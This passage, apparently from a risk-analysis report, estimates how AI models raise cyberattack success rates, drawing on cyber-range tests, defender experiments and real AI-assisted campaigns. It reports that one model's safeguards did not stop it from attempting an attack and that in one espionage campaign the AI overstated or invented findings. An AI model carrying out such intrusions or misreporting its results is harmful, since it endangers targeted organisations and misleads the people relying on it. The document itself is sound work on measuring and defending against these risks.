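The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to release it for download by the end of that month. According to UK AISI and CAISI, the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of developing attacks on browser software, it never achieved the most severe result in 41 tasks, whereas the best models achieved it in 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security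 Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to basic hacking knowledge than to reliability and efficiency over long operations. An open-weight model may therefore complete an attack once long before it can do so regularly.

### From a score to a date

With an estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models, an analyst can use a closed model's score to forecast what open-weight models will be able to do in a particular period. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would make a comparable model available to download between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 provides a partial check on this forecast. It had nearly caught up by the end of July, less than four months after the announcement, with one success in 10 runs and an average of 17 steps, compared with 3 in 10 and 22 steps for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. GPT-6.2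 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, according to TRT Haber, so the same lag would put its open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

Before that date, the score describes attackers who have somehow got unrestricted access to the closed model. Afterwards, it also describes anyone who can run the open one. In the earlier worked estimate, groups with unrestricted access succeeded in 6.4% of attempts and other groups in 1%. Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 January, nobody gets past its safeguards, and every group switches to an open-weight equivalent on the day it appears. With a lag of four months, the average success rate for the year is

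(4 × 1% + 8 × 6.4%) ÷ 12 = 4.6%

A lag of seven months gives 3.3%, and a lag of ten months gives 1.9%. The model's score on the range is the same in all three cases.

This calculation could easily be wrong, for two reasons. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The calculation also assumes that companies' defences stay the same until criminals get the model.

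### What a larger budget buys

AISI's series on time horizons tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable across models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that both the limit and its simple scaffolding understate what models can do. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but anyone who uses the horizon to predict attacks is assuming that attackers would also stop after 2.5 million tokens.

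The assumed token budget makes a big difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also makes the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so the model that succeeded in 6 of 10 runs would have scored zero at 2.5 million.

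AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* examined budgets by testing seven models on two ranges. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that hacking agents' performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found the same pattern on shorter tasks, where each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. It gives the illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens would add about 18 points. The gains must eventually shrink because no success rate can exceed 100%, and each doubling takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

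Even so, the costs are low by criminals' standards. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Testers pay for many models, many tasks and several repeats of each, so they need tight limits, while an attacker may care about only one target. The poorest attacker in SaferAI's nine scenarios, an amateur with $1,000, could afford 11 runs at $85. Unless the limit is very high, a test is therefore more likely to underestimate a criminal group's budget than to overestimate it.

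The cost per success, which Irregular proposed and AISI adopted in their joint work, is a better guide to what an attacker can afford. It is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $85 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $850. The figure is high when the token limit is so low that hardly any runs finish. It falls as the limit rises, then increases again because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

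Some evidence suggests that larger budgets eventually stop helping. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which isn't specific to hacking, found that performance levelled off in every period it examined. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times more when it runs to reach the same performance. By this estimate, an attacker can partly make up for a weaker open-weight model by using much more computing power to run it, but mainly on easier tasks. Performance on AISI's ranges was still rising at 100 million tokens. This doesn't contradict MIRI's finding, because recent models may level off only at larger budgets on long attacks.

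AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. In a test on health questions, where checking is hard, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. On a monitored network, each experiment might alert someone, so a larger budget could help less than it does on an undefended range, or even hurt performance.

How far a model gets with a fixed number of tokens also depends on its scaffolding. After two weeks of improving its scaffolding, UK AISI needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach the same 25% success rate. An attacker with good scaffolding and 10 million tokens might therefore do as well as a tester with basic scaffolding and 77 million.

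### Repeated attempts

A model that fails nine times out of ten is still a threat if the attacker can run it again. If each run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of 10 runs on The Last Ones, which suggests a success rate of p = 10% per run. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten runs (1 − 0.9^10) and reaches 95% after 29 runs. However, one success in 10 runs is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, so the chance of at least one success in ten more runs could be anywhere from 17% to 99%.

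Independence is a fair assumption on a range if every run starts on a fresh copy of the network. It is much less plausible for repeated attacks on one company, because the runs may all fail for the same reason. Suppose the model succeeds in 20% of runs against half of all companies and never against the other half, which lack the flaw it relies on. The average is still 10%, but the chance that ten runs against a randomly chosen company include a success is

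0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 0.45

In the extreme case, the model always succeeds against one company in ten and never against the rest, so repeating the attack doesn't help. For a given average, any variation among companies makes repetition less effective than the formula implies. Each failure also makes it more likely that the company is one of the difficult ones. In the first example, ten failures reduce the probability that the model can succeed there at all from 50% to about 10%.

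A criminal who doesn't care whom he robs can avoid this problem by attacking ten different companies, but a spy who wants one company's secrets can't. Each of the criminal's attempts has an independent 10% chance of success, so the probability of at least one success is back to 65%. However, changing targets doesn't remove causes of failure that lie in the model or in software that all the companies use. If the attacks exploit a flaw in that software and its maker repairs it after the third attempt, the other seven all fail.

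Detection makes repetition less effective as well. Suppose that after each failed run there is a probability d that the company notices and shuts the attacker out for good. He gets another run only if the last one failed and nobody noticed, which has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of success within k runs is then

p × (1 − r^k) ÷ (1 − r)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1 and each failure gets the attacker shut out with probability d = 0.3, his chance of succeeding within k = 10 attempts is 27%, compared with 65% if he could not be shut out. Further attempts add almost nothing, because after ten failures he has almost certainly been shut out. With an open-weight model, only the targeted company can stop him, but the developer of a closed model may also notice the attempts and ban his account, so d then includes both risks.

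Dependence between runs can also help the attacker. Sperisen and colleagues observed one AI model using the progress that a different model had made on the same system, which saved it time and money. Suppose the first run has a 10% chance of success, and the progress left by failed runs raises the chance to 20% for the second and 30% for the third. The probability that at least one run succeeds is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, compared with about 27% if each run has a 10% chance. A company that repairs only part of the damage after an attack could therefore be easier to attack the next time.

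An attacker also has to choose between many short runs and a few long ones. Ten runs of 10 million tokens cost about the same as one run of 100 million. But in AISI's tests of The Last Ones, no run below 30 million tokens reached the end. On that evidence, p is zero for the short runs, and the formula gives zero for any k.

An analyst who puts repeated runs into a risk model has to count them only once. If an attempt means a campaign of ten runs against one company, she should use the probability for the whole campaign, 65%, with the number of campaigns per year. Using 65% with the number of individual runs would count the repetition twice.

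### Deadlines

Time limits how many runs an attacker can make, because the company may find the attacker, repair the flaw or take the system offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. This advice doesn't show how fast companies actually fix them.

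When a test has no deadline, a run that takes two days counts as a full success. To judge real attacks, an analyst needs the share of runs that finish in time. Testers could report this as a curve over hours, much as AISI recommends for tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, but its median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. A company that removed intruders within 12 hours would have stopped more than half of the runs. Small differences in speed matter a lot near such a limit. Kirgis and colleagues note that when time limits cut runs short, slightly more efficient agents can get much better scores.

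An attacker can save time by launching several runs at once, if he can pay for them and the extra activity doesn't give him away. But he can't then use the mistakes from one run to improve the others, and launching them together doesn't help if each run takes longer than he has.

How long a run takes also depends on the defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 took about 4 hours to take over a simulated company network that nobody defended. Against a live AI defender, one run took about 12 hours and another less than 5. Three runs are too few to estimate a typical delay, but a delay can reduce an attacker's chance of success even if it doesn't make any single run less likely to succeed. If a flaw stays open for 24 hours, an attacker who makes one run after another can fit in five runs of the undefended length but only one of the longest. If each run independently has a 10%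 chance of success (p = 0.1), the attacker's overall chance is 41% with five runs and 10% with one.

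## Whether the target resembles the test network

An attack that works on one network may fail on another, whatever AI model the attacker uses. During 2026, evaluators made their test networks more like real ones, some by strengthening the network's design and others by adding defenders. An analyst can use their results to see how much each change matters and whether the effects are regular enough to predict what would happen on an untested network.

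### From a weak network to a hardened one

After Claude Mythos Preview first completed the 32-step attack on the test range The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI concluded only that the model, once given access, could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI left open how the model would do against a well-defended company.

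The range soon became less useful for comparing models. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, in May GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and the later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, also in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed to complete that industrial range. AISI had already announced plans for hardened ranges and ranges with live incident response, because undefended networks would no longer distinguish between the best models' capabilities.

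AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is hardened but has no live response to attacks. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The company does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes three separate systems for managing accounts, one each for the business, its administrators and its researchers. Administrators have a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run protective software. The NCSC's review found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A model had to find a route that the designers didn't know about, whereas on The Last Ones it could follow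 a planted chain of flaws.

The models received a goal and control of the research systems, with no other guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated technical fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than two and a half times the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

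AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's staff overestimated how long the network would go unsolved, even though they had designed it and had tested many models on earlier ones. This is a reason to be cautious about any expert's estimate of how much a particular defence lowers the success rate.

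For a model that succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the same network is about 76% to 100%. Since one model always failed and two others always succeeded, the score mostly shows whether a model is good enough for this network. An analyst can't infer from it what share of other networks the model could take over.

### The differences that remain

Zero Energy still differs from a company's network in many ways. The next table groups the main differences by whether they probably raise or lower the score compared with a real attack.

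| Condition in the test | Condition in the field | Probable effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Safeguards on public versions of the models | Too high |
| Nobody responding to incidents | Anything from nobody to a team on duty day and night | Too high |
| Access to internal services from the start, through a router error | Attackers often have to get inside first | Too high |
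| A Windows protection for login secrets switched off | Switched on in some companies | Too high |
| A narrow technical goal | Data to steal and sell, or a ransom to collect | Too high |
| Limited scaffolding and budget | Whatever the attacker can build or buy | Too low |
| No human guidance | Possibly a skilled operator | Too low |
| No internet access | Attackers can look things up | Too low |
| No real users and no neglected old systems | Both are common | Too low |
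| Software updates from before September 2026 | More recent in some companies, much older in others | Depends on the company |
| Small network without cloud services | Often larger, usually with cloud services | Unclear |

AISI treats the result as a minimum for what the models can do, partly because the models behaved in ways it hadn't seen in any of its earlier ranges. Because of the differences at the top of the table, the result isn't a minimum for how often attackers would succeed. An attacker would still need a way past the developer's safeguards, a way into the network, and a way to avoid or outpace any security team, according to an AISI list that Mathur quotes.

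Some of these conditions were accidental. AISI switched off the Windows protection because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The router error put the models in roughly the position of an intruder who had already broken in but had no password.

How much the router error matters depends on the claim, as with a tight token limit. The error undermines the claim that the models can defeat the network as its designers intended it, but it may make the test more realistic evidence about companies. AISI's review missed the error, according to Diario TI, and companies also make mistakes that their reviewers miss. An analyst would need to know how common errors of similar importance are in real networks, which she can't learn from a test on one network.

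### Companies weaker than the test network

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. Given the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

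Haigh's argument doesn't require Zero Energy to resemble a typical company. It only requires some companies to be easier to attack. Suppose that 30% of companies are at least as weak as Zero Energy in every respect that affects an attack, including having nobody who responds in time. Suppose also that a weaker network is never harder for a model to take over. If an attacker has the unrestricted model and the same starting position, and the true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 76%, he succeeds against at least

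0.3 × 0.76 = 0.23

or 23% of all companies. The test provides no lower limit for the other 70%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

The argument applies only to networks that are weaker than Zero Energy in every respect. It doesn't cover a company with poor passwords and an alert security team, which is weaker in one way and stronger in another. The assumption that weaker networks are never harder to attack may also be wrong in some cases. A large, disorderly network has more flaws, but a model may need longer to find its way around it.

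Haigh gave no figure for the share of companies that are weaker. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 describes basic security problems that have persisted for decades. A substantial share is therefore plausible. However, the NCSC may hear more often from organisations that have been attacked, and those could be weaker than average.

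The same report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a public-facing application or remote service. The models in Zero Energy started with access to the network, so the test doesn't show how often they could gain that access themselves.

### Adding AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks, some of them protected by an AI defender. It reports attacker success of 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. These ranges alone don't establish that defenders cut an attacker's chances at least roughly in half.

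The 41% and 55% figures come from different networks. The 41% comes from eight open-source test networks, where the attacker found 67 of 164 hidden flags within an hour per network. The researchers later added defenders to only two of these networks. The 55% comes from a commercial range that imitates a technology company, where the attacker took over 11 machines without a defender and 6 with one. The 55% is therefore a share of the undefended result, not a success rate.

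The summary also leaves out the defences that worked badly. On the open-source networks, the researchers tried a defender on a single machine, a defender on every machine, and one defender with central control of all machines. On the commercial ranges, they compared Opus 4.6 as the defender with a smaller model, alias2-mini. The table below shows the attacker's results, counted in flags for the open-source networks and in machines for the commercial ranges.

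| Network | Defender | Undefended result | Defended result | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | On one machine | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 6 machines | On every machine, or central | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 machines | On one machine | 20 | 18 to 21 | 90% to 105% |
| 30 machines | On every machine, or central | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 | 11 | 100% |
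| Military exercise | Either model | 16 | 0 | 0% |

The defenders had administrator access to the machines they protected, and on the commercial ranges they also knew the layout and had a 30-minute head start. The attacker was instructed to be stealthy but still set off thousands of alerts. The researchers therefore think they probably overestimated how well defenders detect attacks.

The researchers' scoring also helped the defenders, because it counted only what the attacker took. On the 30-machine network, the defenders that kept the attacker out did so by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, and this did not count against them. A company that did the same would shut out its own staff and customers.

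On the company range, the fall from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because an earlier undefended session had also ended with 6 machines after some machines crashed. The attacker also still gained control of the system that manages all the company's accounts. The defender therefore reduced the damage by 45% as measured by the number of machines, but only delayed the attacker's control of the network, which is closer to success in a risk model.

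The military exercise, which simulates two connected organisations, has a different problem because its runs differed in length. Without defenders, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over 16 machines, and it took over only 3 in the first session, which lasted about 4 hours. The two runs with defenders lasted about 7 hours and less than 5. The researchers ended those runs because the attacker had stopped making progress, so more time might not have helped it. But comparing 16 machines with none in the defended runs exaggerates what the defenders achieved in the time available.

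The run with alias2-mini as the defender suggests that some of the protection came from the network itself. That defender put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of on the ones it was meant to protect, and it never detected the attack. The attacker failed anyway, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. Without an undefended run of the same length, we can't tell how much protection either defender added.

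Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and the others work for the company that supplied the commercial ranges. Independent replication would therefore be valuable, though these ties don't invalidate the results, many of which are unflattering to the smaller model.

### Twenty experiments on two networks

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 further experiments on the same two commercial ranges. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether investigators could still identify state-backed hacking groups if those groups used AI. They had Opus 4.6 imitate five known groups, each against two defenders on two networks, and gave each attack about five and a half hours.

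They report that the attacker compromised the company network in all 10 experiments and the military network in none. Neither the imitated group nor the defender changed this outcome. The defender did affect how far the attacker got on the company network, an average of 4.6 machines against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini.

Two experiments in this count are hard to classify. In each, the attacker took over two machines. Balassone and colleagues classed the one on the company network as a compromise. They classed the one on the military network as a successful defence because the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended. If two machines always count as a compromise, the totals are 10 of 10 for the company network and 1 of 10 for the military network. If a compromise requires three, they are 9 of 10 and 0 of 10. The difference between the networks is large either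 way.

Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the layout of the military network, which is divided into isolated parts so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. But the company network also had preset passwords that its owners had never changed, including on its security software, while the military network had stronger passwords. The researchers found that changing preset passwords on security tools before the attack helped more than any other defensive action. With only two networks, which differ in both layout and passwords, the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

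The experiments also can't show what the defenders contributed, because all of them included a defender. In earlier tests without a defender, the military network had already avoided a complete takeover for more than five and a half hours.

The study ran 20 experiments on only two networks, so its sample size for predicting results on other networks is closer to 2 than to 20. If the 20 experiments were independent draws from a class of networks, 10 compromises would give a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70% for the success rate in that class. Counting each network as one draw gives one compromise in two, with an interval of about 9% to 91%. Even the wider interval assumes random selection, but the two networks were not chosen at random.

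### Why a fixed discount doesn't work

Analysts could use a single multiplier to convert undefended scores into defended ones only if it were about the same for different networks, defenders and attackers. For example, if defenders always left an attacker with 30% of its undefended success rate, a score of 0.6 would become 0.18 on any defended network.

The results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* contradict this even with a single attacking model. The share of the score that remained ranged from 0% to 105%, so a score of 0.6 could become anything from 0 to 0.63. Averaging the shares wouldn't help, because the average depends on how many good and bad defences the researchers included.

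A summary figure can also change meaning as people repeat it. Balassone and colleagues describe the earlier result as a reduction in attacker success *by* 0% to 55%, but the original describes a reduction *to* 0% to 55%. If the undefended score is 0.6 and each figure is a share of that score, the defended score is between 0.27 and 0.6 in the first version and between 0 and 0.33 in the second.

In the experiments on the 30-machine network, protecting one machine barely affected the attack, while protecting all of them stopped it. An analyst should therefore ask how much of a company's network the defence covers and whether anyone acts on what it detects, not just whether the company has monitoring.

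As an illustration, suppose that 30% of companies have no defenders, 35% have defenders who cover a small part of the network, and 35% have defenders who cover everything. If partial coverage leaves 95% of a 0.6 success rate and full coverage leaves none, the overall rate is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.57 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.38

If all the defended companies had partial coverage, the rate would be 0.58, and if they all had full coverage, it would be 0.18. The share of companies with defenders is 70% in every case. The 95% and the zero are rough values from one small network and one attacking model, so they might differ for a better model.

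### Single products and whole networks

Testers can also make a test more realistic by using real products as targets. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, models pursue security objectives on real software and hardware and look for flaws that nobody has yet reported. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest category, Elite.

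Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that the labels don't reliably predict how well AI systems will do. If a company's products fall into the Medium category, an analyst shouldn't assume that they are easier to attack than Hard ones.

A success rate on single products also doesn't determine the success rate on a network that contains them. Suppose a company exposes five products and a model has an independent 30% chance of breaking each. If breaking any one is enough, the attacker succeeds with probability

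1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

If the attacker has to break all five in turn, his chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Dividing a network into isolated parts moves it from the first case towards the second, which is one reason its layout can matter so much.

An attacker may not need to break any product, because a network can be weak in the way its owners set it up even if each product in it is strong. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* attack on the undefended technology company, the model used no software flaws and relied on passwords that people had left unchanged or reused. This may help explain how GPT-6 Astra could fail against Irregular's fully hardened targets and still take over Zero Energy.

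*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on both kinds of target. The benchmark has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, which represent the outside of a company, and eight simulated networks with 156 machines, which represent the inside. Some of the networks have decoy machines or protective software. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside networks. The systems often failed to link several steps, triggered decoys and left warning signs that a security team could have noticed, although they sometimes got past protective software.

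Given more information about the targets, the same system solved 33.0% of the web tasks and 46.3% of those inside networks. Tests and real attacks therefore also differ in how much the attacker knows beforehand. A former employee might start with a map of the network, but a criminal who picks companies at random would not.

GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, but the similarity between 30% and 31.7% is a coincidence. The 30% is the share of runs that finished a whole attack on one network, while the 31.7% is the share of separate tasks solved across eight. Liu and colleagues cover more networks, so their average depends less on any one design. However, it combines networks with and without defences, so it doesn't measure the effect of defences either.

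### What a defended test has to vary and record

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to start models both outside and inside the network, according to Mathur. Runs that start outside would measure entry and takeover on the same network, so an analyst wouldn't have to multiply an entry rate from one kind of company by a takeover rate from another.

To measure the effect of defenders, evaluators need to run the same model on the same network with and without them, several times each and with the same time limit. They should also vary the quality of the defence, for example by comparing protective software alone, staff who respond during office hours, and staff who respond at any hour. The networks also need to differ in a planned way. Building one network in four versions, divided or undivided and with preset or changed passwords, would separate two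 explanations that the 20 experiments could not.

Adding networks is more useful than adding runs. Suppose a model takes control of 8 of 20 networks that evaluators chose at random from designs typical of mid-sized companies. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate across all such networks is about 22% to 61%. If the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a given network, as on Zero Energy, ten more runs on each would hardly narrow this interval. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, one run with defenders and one without on each of the 20 networks would cost less than $7,000 in total. The main expense would be building realistic networks and paying people to defend them.

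For every run, the evaluators should record when the first alert appeared, when someone responded, when the defenders removed the attacker, and when the attacker reached the goal. Detecting an attack isn't enough to stop it. In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, the fastest detection took 8 minutes, and the attacker still took over the entire network. Even in a test without defenders, evaluators can log alerts so that specialists can estimate when a real team would have stepped in. But such a log can't replace a defended run, because the attacker might have behaved differently if alerts had led to a response.

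Evaluators should also record whether the company's services stayed available, since a defender who shuts everything down hasn't protected the business. Other researchers need to know what information the defenders had, how much of a head start they got, which protections were off, how recent the software updates were, and what errors the evaluators found afterwards. Evaluators should define success before the test and report more than one measure of it, such as the number of machines lost and whether the attacker gained control of the whole network.

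An analyst can then weight the results by how common each kind of network and defence is among the companies she is studying. She needs survey data and ranges that cover the common kinds. AISI notes that most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security, so a network like Zero Energy, which is entirely on the company's own premises, is unusual. Adding a security team to it would make the result more relevant to companies with such networks, but a result for typical companies would also require ranges with cloud services.

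## Whether real incidents and field trials can check the estimate

An estimate such as the earlier 3.7% for the criminal group can be wrong in ways that no test on a simulated network would reveal, so some people hold that only field evidence can validate it. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, leans that way, noting that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws. Others reply that the known attacks are too few and too unrepresentative to validate anything. Even *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of such attacks, warns that its counts reflect only what people noticed and wrote up.

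A complete list of attempts and their outcomes would show whether the estimate is right. Nobody has one, but some recent cases come much closer than others.

### An espionage campaign against thirty targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using its coding tool, Claude Code, to hack into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

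The company estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

If a handful means three to six, the group got into 10% to 20% of its 30 targets. For five successes in 30, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 34%, and this assumes that the targets resemble those of other attackers. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it may have missed targets that the group attacked by other means. No one knows how many of these targets the group would have got into without AI, so the case can't be used to estimate uplift.

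The 80% to 90% is the share of the labour done by AI, not a probability of success, so it is mostly relevant to the number of attempts. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, and an operation takes the same total effort with AI as without it, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations.

The case is more useful for showing what tests leave out. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. On a cyber range, evaluators can check automatically whether a model has reached its goal, so the test may not capture the time an attacker would spend checking false claims. An analyst whose causal diagram left out this checking could now add it.

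The campaign can't show whether an estimate of attackers' success was too high or too low, though. Anthropic had measured a doubling of cyber capabilities in six months and expected further growth, but it was struck by how quickly attackers used them at scale. Almost any number of campaigns would be consistent with an expectation of growth, so this one didn't test a forecast.

### Confirmed AI involvement and press claims

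By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 289 attacks since January 2023, 177 of them from 2026. It lists 146 as confirmed, meaning the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. In another 110 cases, a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The evidence for the remaining 33 is thin. In 170 of all the listed attacks, nobody has named the model, so an analyst can't match the attack with a test score.

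News reports can also claim more than the evidence supports. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described exploit_agent, a system that studies newly released software patches, works out what they fix and attacks websites that haven't installed them. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) presents this as the first attack that AI ran from end to end. But the words he quotes from Google refer only to automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which are two stages of an attack.

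There is good evidence that someone used the system. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's investigators found it on an exposed server next to data stolen from victims. The finding also marks a change, because IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* reports that in September Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets. Neither account of the November finding gives the number of websites the system attacked or entered.

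Official warnings also show that attackers use AI, but not how often they succeed. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI framework, since at least August. According to the bureau's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once. India's cyber agency, CERT-In, warned the same month of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

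Claims about a general rise in attacks are weaker still. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* describes a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which found increases of 30% to 100% in breaches. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase, and Rapid7 saw more low-level attacks but no increase in severe ones. The article reports that the British prime minister said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions used AI. It also mentions a $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but gives no evidence that AI played a part. Security companies could have had a busy month for many reasons, including the serious software flaws that became known that month.

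### A criminal campaign with a count of attempts

Some attackers carelessly left their control panels open to anyone on the web, exposing a rare record of both successful and failed attacks. *Inside Cairn* (2026), by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, describes these exposed panels for Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates AI agents. NorForge considers more than 20 of them malicious. Fourteen of those probably belonged to one Chinese-speaking group, which had started over 1,100 attack projects, mainly against online shops.

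Reuters identified victims from the group's activity. According to *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, the Reuters report carried by The Business Times, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks and broke into over 100. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* counts 1,269 projects across three groups of attackers, 1,139 of them from the Chinese-speaking group, and gives an average success rate of about 10%. The reports differ slightly on how many attempts each group made, but every count gives a success rate between 8% and 10%. With over a thousand attempts, the sampling error is less than two percentage points either way.

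The campaign also provides an example of a real attacker's budget, which Fagerland estimated at about $5,000 in tokens, or $50 per success and roughly $4 per attempt. AISI's testers spent up to about $85 on a single run of The Last Ones. A criminal who can choose among many victims may prefer to spend little on each, so testers can spend far more per target than a criminal would.

Replacing the worked estimate's invented 20% chance of getting inside a company with 9%, the midpoint of the 8% to 10% range, would lower the overall probability of success from 3.7% to (0.5 × 0.09 × 0.32) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.019, or 1.9%. The 20% applied only to groups with unrestricted access to the model, so the other groups' overall success rate stays at 1%. The substitution is uncertain because these agents broke into websites, which don't necessarily lead to a company's internal network. SharkNinja, one of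 the victims, said the attack had hit a standalone site with product information. Reuters couldn't determine how much data the attackers took.

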